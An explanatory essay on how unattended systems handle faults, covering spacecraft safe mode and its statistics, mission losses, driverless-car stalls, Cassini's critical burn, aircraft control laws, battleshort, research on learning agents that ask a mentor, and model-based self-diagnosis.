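Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019), in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, note that a spacecraft in safe mode must hold an orientation in which it has enough power, keeps a stable temperature and can receive commands. It typically gets there in four steps:

1. A monitor detects a trigger, and the computer stops carrying out the mission's stored commands.
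2. The spacecraft cuts power to its instruments and other non-essential equipment.
3. If it has lost control of its orientation, it regains control before doing anything else, because a tumbling spacecraft can overheat, freeze or drain its battery.
4. It turns its solar panels toward the Sun and listens through a low-gain antenna, which needs no precise aim but carries data slowly.

It then waits for controllers, who may not learn of the problem until the next scheduled radio contact. Once they have a link, they download the diagnostic data, look for the cause, and switch the subsystems back on in sequence.

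The wait can last days or months. New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its closest approach to Pluto, because of a timing problem in a command sequence. NASA planned to resume science on 7 July, and the spacecraft lost some data but met its main objectives. In 2009, engineers kept the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter in safe mode from 26 August to 8 December. A spacecraft can wait that long in a stable orbit, but not during a manoeuvre it can attempt only once, so engineers sometimes suppress safe mode at critical moments.

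### Silence as a fault

A spacecraft whose receiver has failed cannot receive a command from Earth to switch to the spare. Engineers therefore give it a command-loss timer, like the one among Parker's triggers, which restarts whenever a command arrives. If the timer reaches zero, the software treats the receiver as failed and switches to backup radio equipment, enters safe mode, or does both.

A spacecraft may also stop receiving commands because a ground antenna is out of service or because someone programmed the spacecraft wrongly, as happened with the Viking 1 lander on Mars. Switching to another receiver helps only if the first one has failed.

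The countdown must be longer than the longest silence the mission plans for. If it were shorter than Parker's gaps in contact, for example, the probe would enter safe mode during normal operation. But the countdown must also be short enough to leave the spacecraft time to try its backup equipment before power or propellant runs out.

A fully autonomous spacecraft normally receives no commands, so a command-loss timer would eventually expire even if the spacecraft were healthy. The software could try each receiver in turn, but if none picked up a command, it could not distinguish a total radio failure from having no one on the other end. Waiting longer would not help in either case, so the designers would have to give the spacecraft something else to do.

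### How often spacecraft stop

Pujari and colleagues analysed 240 entries into safe mode by 21 interplanetary spacecraft, beginning with NASA's Galileo, launched in 1989. Using fitted models, they estimated a mean of 245 days between events and a mean recovery time of about 56 hours. At those rates, recovery takes up roughly 1% of a mission. The interruption can last longer than the recovery, because controllers first have to discover that the spacecraft has stopped.

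Even an unlucky mission loses only a small share of its time to safe mode. Pujari and colleagues ran a million simulations of a proposed Mars orbiter's six-year mission, with one radio contact every three days. In 99.7% of the runs, the orbiter spent no more than about 82 days in safe mode, or 3.7% of the mission.

To describe the gaps between events, they used a Weibull distribution, which engineers often use for the time until something fails. It gives the probability that a spacecraft goes at least a time *t* without another event:

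*R*(*t*) = exp[−(*t*/*θ*)^*β*]

The scale *θ*, here 227.9 days, stretches or shrinks the curve. The shape *β*, here 0.867, determines how the risk changes with time since the last event. If *β* were 1, the failure rate would be constant, as in the standard reliability formula. The risk rises with time if *β* is above 1, as it does for parts that wear out, and falls if *β* is below 1, as it is here.

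The chance of another event falls modestly as time passes since the last one. According to the fitted curve, a spacecraft has about a 0.58% chance of an event in the next day after 10 days without one, and about a 0.36% chance after a year. Roughly 80% of gaps between events end within 400 days.

The falling risk has two possible explanations. Engineers may not have fully removed the cause of one event, so another soon follows. Or the data may combine troublesome spacecraft with reliable ones. A spacecraft that has gone a year without an event is more likely to be a reliable one, so the average risk among spacecraft that haven't had another event falls with time, even if the risk for each spacecraft is constant. In that case, a quiet year would not make a troublesome spacecraft any less likely to have another event.

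Recovery times follow a different pattern, best fitted by a mixture of two Weibull distributions in which about 95% of recoveries average two days and the other 5% cluster around nine. A mixture also fitted the gaps between events more closely, but Pujari and colleagues rejected that mixture as overfitted, using a test that penalises a model for each extra parameter. *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, 2018) explains the method in more detail.

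Several assumptions lie behind these figures:

- The analysis treats all events as independent draws from one population, although the mean gap was 186 days for one Mars mission and 276 days for a mission with solar-electric engines.
- It excludes cascades, in which one entry into safe mode leads to another.
- It leaves out Galileo's recovery times, and the recovery times of some other events are missing.
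- It ignores unfinished gaps, such as the time between a spacecraft's last event and the end of its mission. This probably makes the mean gap look shorter than it was.

### Ten years without help

A spacecraft that entered safe mode once every 245 days would do so about 15 times in a ten-year mission. If it could not leave safe mode by itself and nobody answered, its working life would end after 245 days on average, with 93% of the mission left.

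Suppose instead that the spacecraft can recover unaided, and that each recovery succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it survives all 15 events is *p*^15, which is about 46% if *p* is 0.95 and about 86% if *p* is 0.99. For a 95% chance of surviving the ten years, *p* would have to be about 0.9966, which means about one failure in 290 recoveries.

These values of *p* are assumptions, and the study cannot be used to refine them because the recoveries it records relied on people. Even if all 240 recoveries had been unaided and successful, they would show with 95% confidence only that *p* is at least about 0.988, which corresponds to an 83% chance of surviving ten years.

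The assumption that recoveries are independent is also doubtful. If 5% of spacecraft had a flaw that made every recovery fail, and the rest always recovered, the chance of recovering from the first event would still be 0.95, but 95% of the spacecraft would survive however many events followed. Wear could lower survival instead, because each event may use up propellant or a spare part, making later recoveries less likely to succeed.

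### When the stopped state is dangerous

NASA lost Mars Global Surveyor after its crisis mode put the spacecraft in danger. The orbiter had worked for ten years when contact ended on 2 November 2006. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) traces the loss to an attempt to correct a mismatch in the orbiter's memory. In September 2005, controllers had updated the direction in which the main antenna should point in an emergency, entering the new value into two redundant control systems at different times and with slightly different precision. The mismatch was harmless, but when the team tried to remove it in June 2006, they wrote data to the wrong memory addresses. This disabled the limits on the solar arrays' movement and corrupted the antenna's emergency direction.

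The errors went unnoticed for five months. Then a command to move the arrays drove one of them against its mechanical stop. The fault-protection software treated the array as stuck and turned the spacecraft to its emergency orientation, which exposed one of the batteries to direct sunlight. When that battery overheated, the power software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging it. The other battery could not carry the whole load, and both ran down, probably within 12 hours.

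Controllers could do nothing in that time. During a 13-minute contact after the array fault, the spacecraft's data showed many alarms but no immediate danger. About two hours later, controllers could no longer detect its normal signal because the antenna was pointing away from Earth. The batteries ran out long before a command-loss timer set for several days would have expired.

In terms of the earlier rule, *r* was close to 1. Controllers expected the spacecraft to survive in the emergency orientation, but it did not, because that battery was exposed to the Sun. The corrupted antenna direction was a separate error in the crisis mode, which normal operation would not have revealed. A simple comparison of the stored direction with Earth's known position could have caught it at any time in those five months. NASA concluded that the team should have reviewed the spacecraft's control parameters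 periodically.

Lunar Trailblazer, a small NASA probe for mapping water on the Moon, had a more direct flaw. It launched on 26 February 2025 and lost contact the next day. NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) found a sign error in a value engineers had written into a command sequence. Safe mode used that value to aim the solar arrays, so it pointed them away from the Sun. NPR (2026), which obtained the report through a Freedom of Information request, reported that the error was 180 degrees and that the mission cost $72 million.

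The spacecraft could have survived turning its arrays the wrong way once. Controllers found the error and turned the arrays back, but they did not correct the setting in the spacecraft's permanent memory, so every reset restored the wrong setting. Other faults made resets frequent. The software's limit for detecting excess voltage was too low, so it kept responding to overvoltages that had not occurred. That response was supposed to stop the safe-mode sequence, but a bug kept it from doing so, and the two routines issued conflicting commands to the arrays. Another fault response caused the power supply to reset.

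For four hours, people could detect the probe's carrier signal, and they had prepared files to turn the arrays and correct both safe mode and the voltage limit. But a reset had left the radio misconfigured, so it accepted no commands. When the radio restarted with the right configuration, the battery failed within five minutes.

NASA concluded that any one of these anomalies could have been recoverable given enough time. It also found that the team had never run an end-to-end test of the arrays with the final flight software, which should have revealed the sign error. An engineer had worked out the correct voltage limit before launch, but nobody transferred it to the software. The board criticised the design for letting two parallel authorities, instead of one, put the spacecraft into a safe state. A crisis mode that takes precedence over normal operation can still fail if two emergency routines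 can override each other.

The spacecraft in the safing study came out of safe mode many times, so these losses don't show that stopping is usually dangerous. They do support the concern that rarely used fallbacks may have faults that stay hidden until an emergency. Lunar Trailblazer's repeated resets also resemble the cascades that the safing study excludes, so the study's average recovery time is a poor guide to such cases.

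A correctly designed safe mode can also fail because of its surroundings. In June 2018, a dust storm on Mars blocked almost all sunlight from reaching the Opportunity rover, so its solar panels could not recharge its batteries enough for even minimal operation. NASA sent more than 1,000 signals without a reply before it ended the mission in February 2019.

### Stopping in traffic

A spacecraft between planets can suspend its work without getting in anyone's way, but a driverless car that stops often blocks traffic. When the car cannot or should not continue its trip, it should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, a stable state, usually a stop, meant to reduce the risk of a crash. A parking space is a better place to stop than a traffic lane, but a car with a serious fault may be unable to get that far.

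Waiting for help can also leave a car blocking traffic when nothing in the car has failed. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

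A made-up example shows why such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 500 cars each need an answer after every 50 minutes of driving, they send about 10 requests a minute, and hardly any car has to wait. If a power cut makes each car need an answer after every five minutes of driving, the staff can still answer only 40 requests a minute. Each car then gets an answer once every 12.5 minutes, driving for five of those minutes and standing still for the other 7.5.

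A staff that is ample on an ordinary day can therefore be far too small in an emergency that affects every car. This is another example of correlated failure, because the cars all depend on the same limited supply of help. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, notes that some robotaxis also blocked others, so clearing the road could mean moving particular cars first. That may be difficult if the operator treats each car as independent.

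Waymo gives no figure for the number of delayed requests, so the 7,000 crossings do not give a failure rate. The company says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early deployment. It is now giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, with less need for confirmation. During the power cut, it paused its service and directed the cars to pull over and park, which required a working link to the fleet.

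If no one had answered, a car that needed confirmation could have stayed in the road until someone moved it. A fully autonomous car needs a rule for when no one answers. It might wait for a fixed time and then look for a place to park, although it would have to drive through the same dark junctions to get there.

### AI agents that ask a mentor

AI researchers have developed a similar approach for systems that learn. Many learning algorithms try different actions and keep the ones that work, which assumes the system can recover from its mistakes. When some mistakes are permanent, the system can instead ask a mentor what to do.

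In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter construct an agent that judges its options by how badly they could turn out under the explanations of the world that it still finds plausible. With enough pessimism, the agent is very likely to avoid causing any event of a given kind that has never happened before, including harmful events, even though nobody has defined "bad" for it. The agent also performs at least as well as its mentor. But the construction is idealised, and Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm for a powerful version of it.

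The right response to an emergency may be unprecedented too, and a pessimistic agent could reject an untried manoeuvre even if every familiar action led to disaster.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give a guarantee that comes with an explicit algorithm. In their model, the agent faces a new situation in each round and either acts or asks the mentor. Each action has some probability *μ* of avoiding catastrophe in that round, where a catastrophe is any harm that cannot be repaired. The probability of avoiding catastrophe over all *T* rounds is the product

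*μ*₁ × *μ*₂ × … × *μ*ₜ (with *t* = *T*)

Small risks therefore compound over many rounds, as they do over repeated recoveries. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period minus the agent's own. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want this regret to approach zero as *T* grows, and the agent to ask the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

They first prove that this is impossible in general. In the worst case, an agent that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor could avoid one with certainty. They then show that both aims can be met under some assumptions.

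The most important assumption is that the agent can transfer advice between similar situations. Suppose that the agent is in situation *x* and borrows the action that the mentor would take in a different situation, *x*′. The resulting change in safety must be no more than

*L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′)

for some constant *L*. The mentor must also follow a fixed policy, from a class of policies that the agent knows and that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force a learner to make. It has to be finite. A weaker measure is enough if the adversary can choose only a spread of possible situations and not the exact one. Finally, the mentor answers every question at once.

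*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where an action can permanently change what happens later. The paper presents its result as possibly the first formal proof that an agent can earn high rewards and become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment without resets.

### When the mentor falls silent

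In these results, "self-sufficient" means that the agent's rate of questions approaches zero, though the total number may keep growing. For example, if the total grew with the square root of the number of rounds, the agent would ask 100 questions in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million. The rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%, but the agent would never stop needing its mentor.

If the mentor stops answering, the agent can still use the mentor's earlier answers. If *L* is 0.02 and the nearest situation in which the mentor gave advice is half a unit away, the borrowed action is at most one percentage point less safe than the mentor's own choice. At ten units, it could be up to 20 points less safe. The old answers are likely to be least reliable in an emergency, which will probably be far from anything the agent has asked about.

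Engineers can reduce that distance before the mission by running the agent through simulated emergencies while the mentor is still available. The amount of practice needed depends on *L*. The 2024 algorithm does not require a value for *L*, but anyone deciding when it is safe to remove the mentor would need at least an upper limit for it.

The agent could also wait. The 2024 model has no separate waiting option, because the agent either acts or asks in every round and always gets an answer when it asks. Designers would have to add a waiting action and show that it is safe in the agent's surroundings. For example, a software agent that pauses halfway through moving a database might leave the records unusable for everyone else.

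Guessing has no comparable guarantee. Plaut and colleagues consider the problem hopeless for an agent that can learn only by trying actions, because "any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster". They cite other methods that satisfy safety constraints without outside help, but those methods make the strong assumptions that the agent knows a strictly safe policy from the start, observes the safety costs of its actions, and returns to a fresh starting state at regular intervals.

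Safe mode is an attempt to give a spacecraft a policy that engineers know before launch to be safe. Temperature and power sensors show some of the harm its actions cause. But an unattended mission cannot start over, since a reboot can restore the computer's memory but cannot recharge a dead battery.

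## Continuing the mission through the fault

If safe mode interrupts the engine burn that puts a spacecraft into orbit around a planet, the spacecraft could stay healthy but fly past the planet and never return. Engineers often design the crisis mode to complete events like this, which offer only one chance.

### Cassini's arrival at Saturn

Cassini reached Saturn on 30 June 2004, after a voyage of almost seven years. It had to slow down by about 1,400 miles per hour for the planet's gravity to capture it. Its main engine produced only 100 pounds of thrust, so the burn had to last 96 minutes. A radio signal took an hour and 23 minutes to reach Earth, according to Harwood (2004) in *Cassini mission hinges on Wednesday's engine firing*. If the burn had gone wrong in its first minute, engineers would have found out when it was nearly over, and even an immediate reply would have reached the spacecraft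 more than an hour after the burn's planned end.

Ordinary safe mode would have shut down Cassini's engine. Engineers needed at least 48 hours to bring the spacecraft out of safe mode, partly because its radio link was so slow in that mode, but it had only seven hours to complete the burn. In PBS's *Triumph at Saturn Part II*, a member of the team recalls that Cassini would either enter orbit or become "a billion dollar fly by".

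A short interruption would have been acceptable. If *b* is the burn time that the spacecraft needs, *W* the length of the window and *i* the total length of all interruptions, the spacecraft can still complete the burn when

*i* + *b* ≤ *W*

With *b* at 1.6 hours and *W* at 7, the interruptions could total at most 5.4 hours. A ten-minute restart fits easily within that limit, but a 48-hour safe mode does not. Julie Webster, the lead spacecraft engineer, warned that a late burn might still put Cassini into an orbit the team did not like.

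Stopping the engine would also have done less harm later in the burn. NASA's *Cassini Saturn Orbit Insertion Timeline* puts capture 78 minutes into the burn, and Harwood's *Saturn Orbit Insertion is a time of nervous anticipation* (2004) gives more than 85 minutes as the minimum for any usable orbit. Cassini would have flown past Saturn if the engine had stopped for good after 20 minutes, but a stop after 90 would have left it in a usable orbit, though not the planned one.

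### Halting, repairing and restarting

Engineers wrote the commands for orbit insertion as a critical sequence, one that has to succeed for the mission to succeed. Cassini had only three. The other two covered its launch and the relay of data from Huygens, a probe it released to land on the moon Titan.

Fault protection treats a critical sequence differently from an ordinary one. As Morgan, in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, explains, an ordinary sequence that fault protection has cancelled does not restart by itself. A critical sequence waits until the fault response has finished, then continues. Webster called Cassini's version "mark and rollback", and during the burn it would have worked like this:

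1. A monitor detects a fault, such as too little thrust or an engine pointing the wrong way, and the sequence halts.
2. The fault protection software tries to correct the fault.
3. The sequence goes back to the last point that it marked as good and sends again the commands that put the spacecraft into the right state.
4. About ten minutes after the interruption, the burn resumes on the spare engine, because the first engine needs at least two hours to cool.

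The team also disabled every fault monitor that the burn did not need, but left the monitors for pointing and thrust on. Cassini could complete the burn without its radio, so a radio fault was no reason to stop. It did not need its main computer either, because a separate computer controlled its orientation and could finish the burn alone.

A spacecraft can record an alarm without acting on it. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's guidelines in *Fault Protection* call for the spacecraft to report what each monitor detects, even when engineers have disabled that monitor. If one faulty sensor could trigger a response that would cancel a critical sequence, the guidelines require two independent detections to agree before the response begins.

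The burn succeeded. CBS News' *Home Run For Cassini* reports that the engine fired for 95 minutes while controllers watched events that had already happened. They could follow the burn because NASA, after losing two Mars missions in 1999, had insisted on a simple carrier signal whose frequency would show the spacecraft slowing down. If Cassini had been lost, the signal could have helped them work out how, but it would have reached them too late to save the spacecraft.

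Since the first engine apparently completed the burn without interruption, the burn did not test the restart. The evidence for the restart comes from ground tests, in which engineers ran the sequence many times on a simulator and deliberately made components fail. Bob Mitchell, the program manager, was confident of success but thought such complex software must still contain bugs. The spare engine had never fired, and the JPL guidelines mention many cases in which a backup failed to take over from the primary system.

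Completing a sequence also helps only if its commands are correct. In January 2005, human error kept Cassini from receiving one of the Huygens probe's two data channels during the descent to Titan, according to *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*. The mission still went very well because the two channels carried duplicate instrument data.

### New Horizons at Pluto

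The safe mode that New Horizons entered ten days before its closest approach to Pluto shows how much the timing of a fault matters. Its main computer could not receive a large set of commands while compressing earlier data, so the spacecraft switched to its backup. Scientific work stopped for four days (Lakdawalla, 2015, *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*). The spacecraft lost 30 observations, less than 1% of the science that the team hoped to collect between 4 and 16 July (I-Connect007, *NASA's New Horizons on Track for Pluto Flyby*).

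If the same overload had happened on 13 July, a three-day recovery would have lasted through the closest approach and the mission's most important observations. New Horizons was flying past Pluto and could not turn back for another attempt.

For the flyby, the team planned to use an "encounter mode" in which the spacecraft would enter safe mode only if absolutely necessary, according to the press account *NASA's Pluto-Bound Probe Is Back Online and Ready to Go*. Designers of such a mode have to decide in advance what counts as necessary. The 4 July overload might not have qualified, since NASA found no hardware or software fault. But if the spacecraft had tried to continue, it would have had to drop one of the two tasks or risk another overload.

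### A rule for stopping or continuing

The choice depends on three quantities. Let *P* be the probability that the mission succeeds if the system continues through the fault, and *q* the probability that the system survives if it stops. Let *s* be the share of the mission's value that it can still achieve after stopping. If a failed attempt to continue leaves nothing, continuing is the better choice when

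*P* > *q* × *s*

The figures below are illustrative. In each case, the system has a 70% chance of success if it continues and a 99% chance of surviving if it stops.

| Phase of the mission | *P* | *q* | *s* | *q* × *s* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit insertion with one chance | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Continue |
| Orbit insertion with a second chance a year later | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.79 | Stop |
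| Quiet cruise between planets | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | Stop |

In the first case, stopping would almost certainly save the spacecraft, but a spacecraft that has missed its planet can do little of what its builders wanted. The estimate of *P* doesn't have to be precise, because any chance of success above 5% justifies continuing. This helps with unforeseen faults, for which nobody can calculate *P* with much confidence.

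The second case differs only in what the spacecraft can do afterwards. Hayden and Tumer (2005), in *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events*, call an event "hard" if its failure has irreversible consequences and "soft" if the mission may be able to recover. NASA's NEAR spacecraft had what turned out to be a soft event in December 1998, when its software aborted the burn meant to begin its approach to orbit around the asteroid Eros. NEAR flew past Eros, tried again and entered orbit in February 2000. When engineers plan a route that allows a second attempt, they raise *s* and make it safer to stop.

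The phase of a mission also affects how long a stop can last. During Cassini's cruise to Saturn, engineers allowed two weeks to recover from safe mode. Once in orbit, the spacecraft needed three small course corrections on each loop, and a two-week wait could have taken it off its planned tour. Engineers therefore added a routine that ran an hour after safe mode began and raised the spacecraft's data rate from 5 to 1,896 bits per second. A million bits of diagnostic data would take more than two days to send at the slower rate and about nine minutes at the faster one.

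### Giving up protections in steps

An aircraft in flight can't stop and wait, so it has to keep working after a fault. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers stand between the pilot's controls and the surfaces that steer the plane. The rules by which they turn the pilot's movements into commands are its flight control laws. Airbus aircraft move to simpler laws as sensors or computers fail. On the A320, there are broadly four levels:

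- Under normal law, the computers prevent the pilot from exceeding limits on speed, bank, pitch and the stress on the airframe. They also prevent a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the plane up.
- Under alternate law, the computers still limit the stress on the airframe, but the pilot loses some of the other protections, including the full protection against stalling.
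- Under direct law, the control surfaces move in proportion to the pilot's stick, and none of these protections remains.
- If all the flight control computers fail, the pilot can use the rudder pedals and a wheel that adjusts the tail to keep the plane steady while trying to restart them.

Each level drops functions that depend on the failed equipment and keeps those that don't. For example, a computer without reliable airspeed readings may no longer be able to calculate how close the aircraft is to its speed limit. If it kept enforcing the limit using false readings, it could push the nose the wrong way.

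This design keeps the aircraft flying but gives more of the work to the pilot when things are already going wrong. On Air France Flight 447 in June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft changed to alternate law. The crew pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, which normal law would have prevented, and all 228 people on board died.

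A fully autonomous aircraft would have no pilot to take over the work. Its designers could still reduce its functions in steps, but each level would need its own fallback controller that could fly the aircraft using only the equipment that still worked. They would also have to test the changes between levels. Four levels allow six different drops from a higher level to a lower one, including those that skip a level.

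### Battleshort

Armed forces use a blunter method called battleshort, a setting that bypasses some of a machine's protective cut-outs so that it can finish its mission. Suppose a warship's radar normally switches itself off when it overheats. That protects the radar, but being without it for 20 minutes during an attack could lead to the loss of the ship. With battleshort on, the radar keeps running, even though the heat may ruin it.

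The rule for stopping or continuing gives the same answer. If the radar has a 70% chance of lasting through the attack, and switching it off would probably lose the ship, the radar should stay on, but during a routine patrol it should be switched off to cool.

Battleshort removes the automatic stop but, unlike Cassini's critical sequence, doesn't repair the fault. It also relies on a person to decide whether the emergency justifies the damage and when to restore the cut-outs. In an unattended system, the software would have to make both decisions. Its designers could limit the risk by listing which cut-outs it may bypass and for how long. They would also have to treat cut-outs that protect people, such as a switch that cuts the power when someone opens a high-voltage cabinet, separately from those that protect equipment.

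### Misjudging the phase

A rule that depends on the phase of the mission fails if the system is wrong about the phase. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was supposed to shut off its engines when it touched the ground. In December 1999, as it descended, its legs unfolded, and a sensor on the landing gear registered the movement as a touchdown. According to Hayden and Tumer, the computer relied on this signal alone and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The lander was destroyed. They suggest that checking the altimeter, or whether the legs were still unfolding, could have prevented the loss.

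When the system is unsure of the phase, the two possible errors may have different costs. In the table's figures, stopping during a one-chance orbit insertion lowers the expected value from 0.70 to 0.05, a loss of 0.65. Continuing through a fault in quiet cruise lowers it from 0.99 to 0.70, a loss of 0.29. If *π* is the probability that the system really is in orbit insertion, it should continue when

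*π* × 0.65 > (1 − *π*) × 0.29

This holds when *π* is above about 31%, so the system should continue even if cruise is more likely.

That calculation covers a single fault. If the system stayed in its critical setting by mistake, it would take the same risk at every later fault. With a 70% chance of getting through each fault, it would have about a 17% chance of getting through five. Safe mode, at 99% per fault, would give it about a 95% chance. The critical setting must therefore end reliably. On Cassini, the ordinary background sequence was due to take control no later than 1 hour and 54 minutes after the burn began.

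A clock works for Cassini because engineers knew years ahead when it would arrive, but a driverless car has no such schedule. The car should keep moving through many faults while crossing a railway line, even if the same faults would justify stopping on a quiet road. To apply that rule, it has to detect that it is on the tracks using its map and sensors, which the fault may also have affected.

### When the suppressed alarm is right

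An alarm that would normally stop the system may be false, and during a critical event a false alarm can make the mission fail. In NEAR's aborted burn, for example, the engine's normal start-up produced a sideways acceleration above a limit that engineers had set too low, and the software shut the engine down. The emergency commands for an aborted burn were missing a command. The spacecraft began to tumble and fired its thrusters thousands of times, wasting fuel.

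Cassini's record suggests that safe mode often responds to problems that need not stop an engine burn. The spacecraft entered safe mode six times between 1998 and 2010. One entry came from an attitude-control setting that was too sensitive, and another from a cosmic ray that switched off a radio amplifier, which the orbit insertion burn did not need. But the 2003 entry came from a missing pointing instruction. A similar error during the burn could have sent the thrust in the wrong direction, so Cassini's engineers left the pointing monitors on.

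In 2002, NASA launched the spacecraft CONTOUR to visit comets. Heat from its rocket motor's exhaust destroyed it during the burn to leave Earth orbit. Unlike NEAR, CONTOUR had no measurement that could trigger an abort. Hayden and Tumer note that temperature sensors, together with an engine that could run at lower thrust, might have let it switch to a slower burn.

These cases support different settings for different alarms, but they come from a small collection of failures, which can't show how often each kind of error occurs. Backup hardware makes the choice easier. Suppose an engine alarm has a 30% chance of being right, and ignoring a true alarm always destroys the spacecraft. Ignoring the alarm then gives a 70% chance of success. If changing to a spare engine works 95% of the time, whether or not the alarm is right, the spacecraft should change engines. It should ignore the alarm only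 if the alarm has less than a 5% chance of being right.

Changing engines takes a little time and, in Cassini's case, would have meant losing the scientific observations planned for just after the burn. It also uses up the spare. The JPL guidelines require fault protection to handle only one fault at a time, with recovery from several as a goal, so a second failure during the same burn might have had no planned response.

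### When other people bear the risk

Under the rule, losing the system counts as harm to the mission. But when an unattended machine works near people, continuing may endanger someone who gains nothing from the mission.

Suppose a delivery drone's motor is failing over a town. If the drone continues, it has a 95% chance of delivering its parcel and a 1% chance of falling on someone. If it lands in an empty field at once, it loses the delivery, but the chance of hitting someone drops to 0.01%. The rule favours continuing because it counts only the parcel and the drone. Over 10,000 such faults, drones that continued would hit about 100 people, while drones that landed would hit about one.

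Designers could give injuries a value and add them to the calculation, but then the operator would be deciding how much a risk that other people bear should count. A stricter rule lets the system continue only if doing so puts bystanders at no greater risk than stopping would. Under this rule the drone would have to land, but the car on the railway line could continue, since stopping there endangers its passengers and the people on an approaching train.

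Designers can sometimes arrange a mission so that stopping is safe for other people even when it is bad for the mission. Cassini carried plutonium to power its instruments, and it flew close to Earth in August 1999 to gain speed. Mission planners kept it aimed well away from Earth until the last weeks of the approach, then moved its path closer in small steps. If Cassini had failed before those corrections, it would have passed Earth by a wide margin without getting the boost it needed to reach Saturn.

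## Letting the system diagnose and repair itself

Safe modes and critical sequences both rely on responses that engineers chose before launch. If none of them fits a fault, a spacecraft that can communicate with Earth can wait for engineers to send a new one, but a fully autonomous system has to work out its own. Self-correction means the system diagnoses the fault and changes its own plan, configuration or software.

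### Faults that nobody listed

The best argument for self-correction is the number of possible faults. Williams and Nayak (1996), in *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, argue that a spacecraft could meet too many failure scenarios in its lifetime for engineers to write a response to each one before flight. If it has 80 components that can each fail in only one way, engineers could write 80 responses to single failures, but there are 3,160 possible pairs and 82,160 combinations of three. Combinations matter on a long mission because a part that failed in the second year may still be broken when another fails in the sixth. JPL's guidelines only require fault protection to handle one fault at a time, which leaves most combinations to people on the ground.

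When nobody can help, waiting would use up the rest of the mission, so the earlier rule for stopping, *w* + *r* < *q*, also favours self-correction. Unless the system can still do useful work despite the fault, it should attempt a repair even at a one-in-ten risk of destroying itself.

### Diagnosis from a model

Model-based recovery starts from a description of the system's parts instead of a list of its failures. For each component, engineers write down a few modes and what each one implies. A valve, for instance, can be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed, and nothing flows through it in either of the closed modes. Williams and Nayak built a program called Livingstone that uses such a model for both diagnosis and repair:

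1. The program notes each command and predicts from the model what the sensors should read afterwards.
2. It compares the prediction with the actual readings.
3. If they disagree, it searches for the likeliest set of failures that would explain the readings.
4. It searches for the cheapest commands that would restore the lost function despite those failures.
5. It recommends one action, checks the sensors again, and continues or revises the diagnosis.

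The ranking in step 3 uses Bayes' rule. For a set of failures *f* and sensor readings *o*,

*p*(*f* | *o*) ∝ *p*(*o* | *f*) × *p*(*f*)

The last term is how probable the failures were before the readings came in. If the model shows that *f* could not have produced the readings, *p*(*o* | *f*) is zero and the program discards *f*.

Williams and Nayak tried Livingstone on a simulated spacecraft based on Cassini. Its 80 components had an average of 3.5 modes each, which allows up to about 10^43 combinations, far too many to test one by one. When a candidate explanation contradicts the readings, Livingstone finds the part that causes the contradiction and skips other candidates that contain it. In seven simulated failures it checked between 4 and 16 candidates, and each diagnosis took less than six seconds on a workstation of the time. It usually ended with two explanations. Spacecraft carry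 few sensors because sensors add weight, so the readings often fit more than one failure.

A model can also cover some faults that nobody foresaw. In *Remote Agent Experiment*, Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000) explain that each component in Livingstone has an "unknown" failure mode, which is consistent with any behaviour. The program can therefore diagnose a failed valve even if the failure matches none of the specific faults in the model. But the unknown mode doesn't predict what the valve will do next, so the program can do little except find a configuration that doesn't depend on the valve.

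### Two valves and one flow sensor

Suppose two parallel pipes carry fuel to an engine. Valve A is open, valve B is closed as a spare, and a single sensor measures the total flow. The model predicts normal flow, but the sensor reads zero.

Suppose each valve has a 0.2% chance of sticking shut, and the sensor has a 0.1% chance of failing so that it always reads zero. The program rules out the possibility that nothing has failed, because that contradicts the reading. A failure of valve B alone would not explain the reading either, because B was already closed. The remaining explanations are that valve A has stuck shut, with a probability of about 67%, or that the sensor has failed, with a probability of about 33%. The chance that both have failed is less than 0.1%.

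Closing valve A and then opening valve B is a better repair than only opening B. If the sensor is at fault, fuel is already flowing through A, and opening B as well would double the flow.

| Explanation | Probability | Flow after opening B | Flow after closing A, then opening B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve A is stuck shut | 67% | Normal | Normal |
| The sensor always reads zero | 33% | Double | Normal |

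The second repair works whichever explanation is right. Williams and Nayak count a repair as valid only if it reaches the goal from every state the diagnosis has not ruled out.

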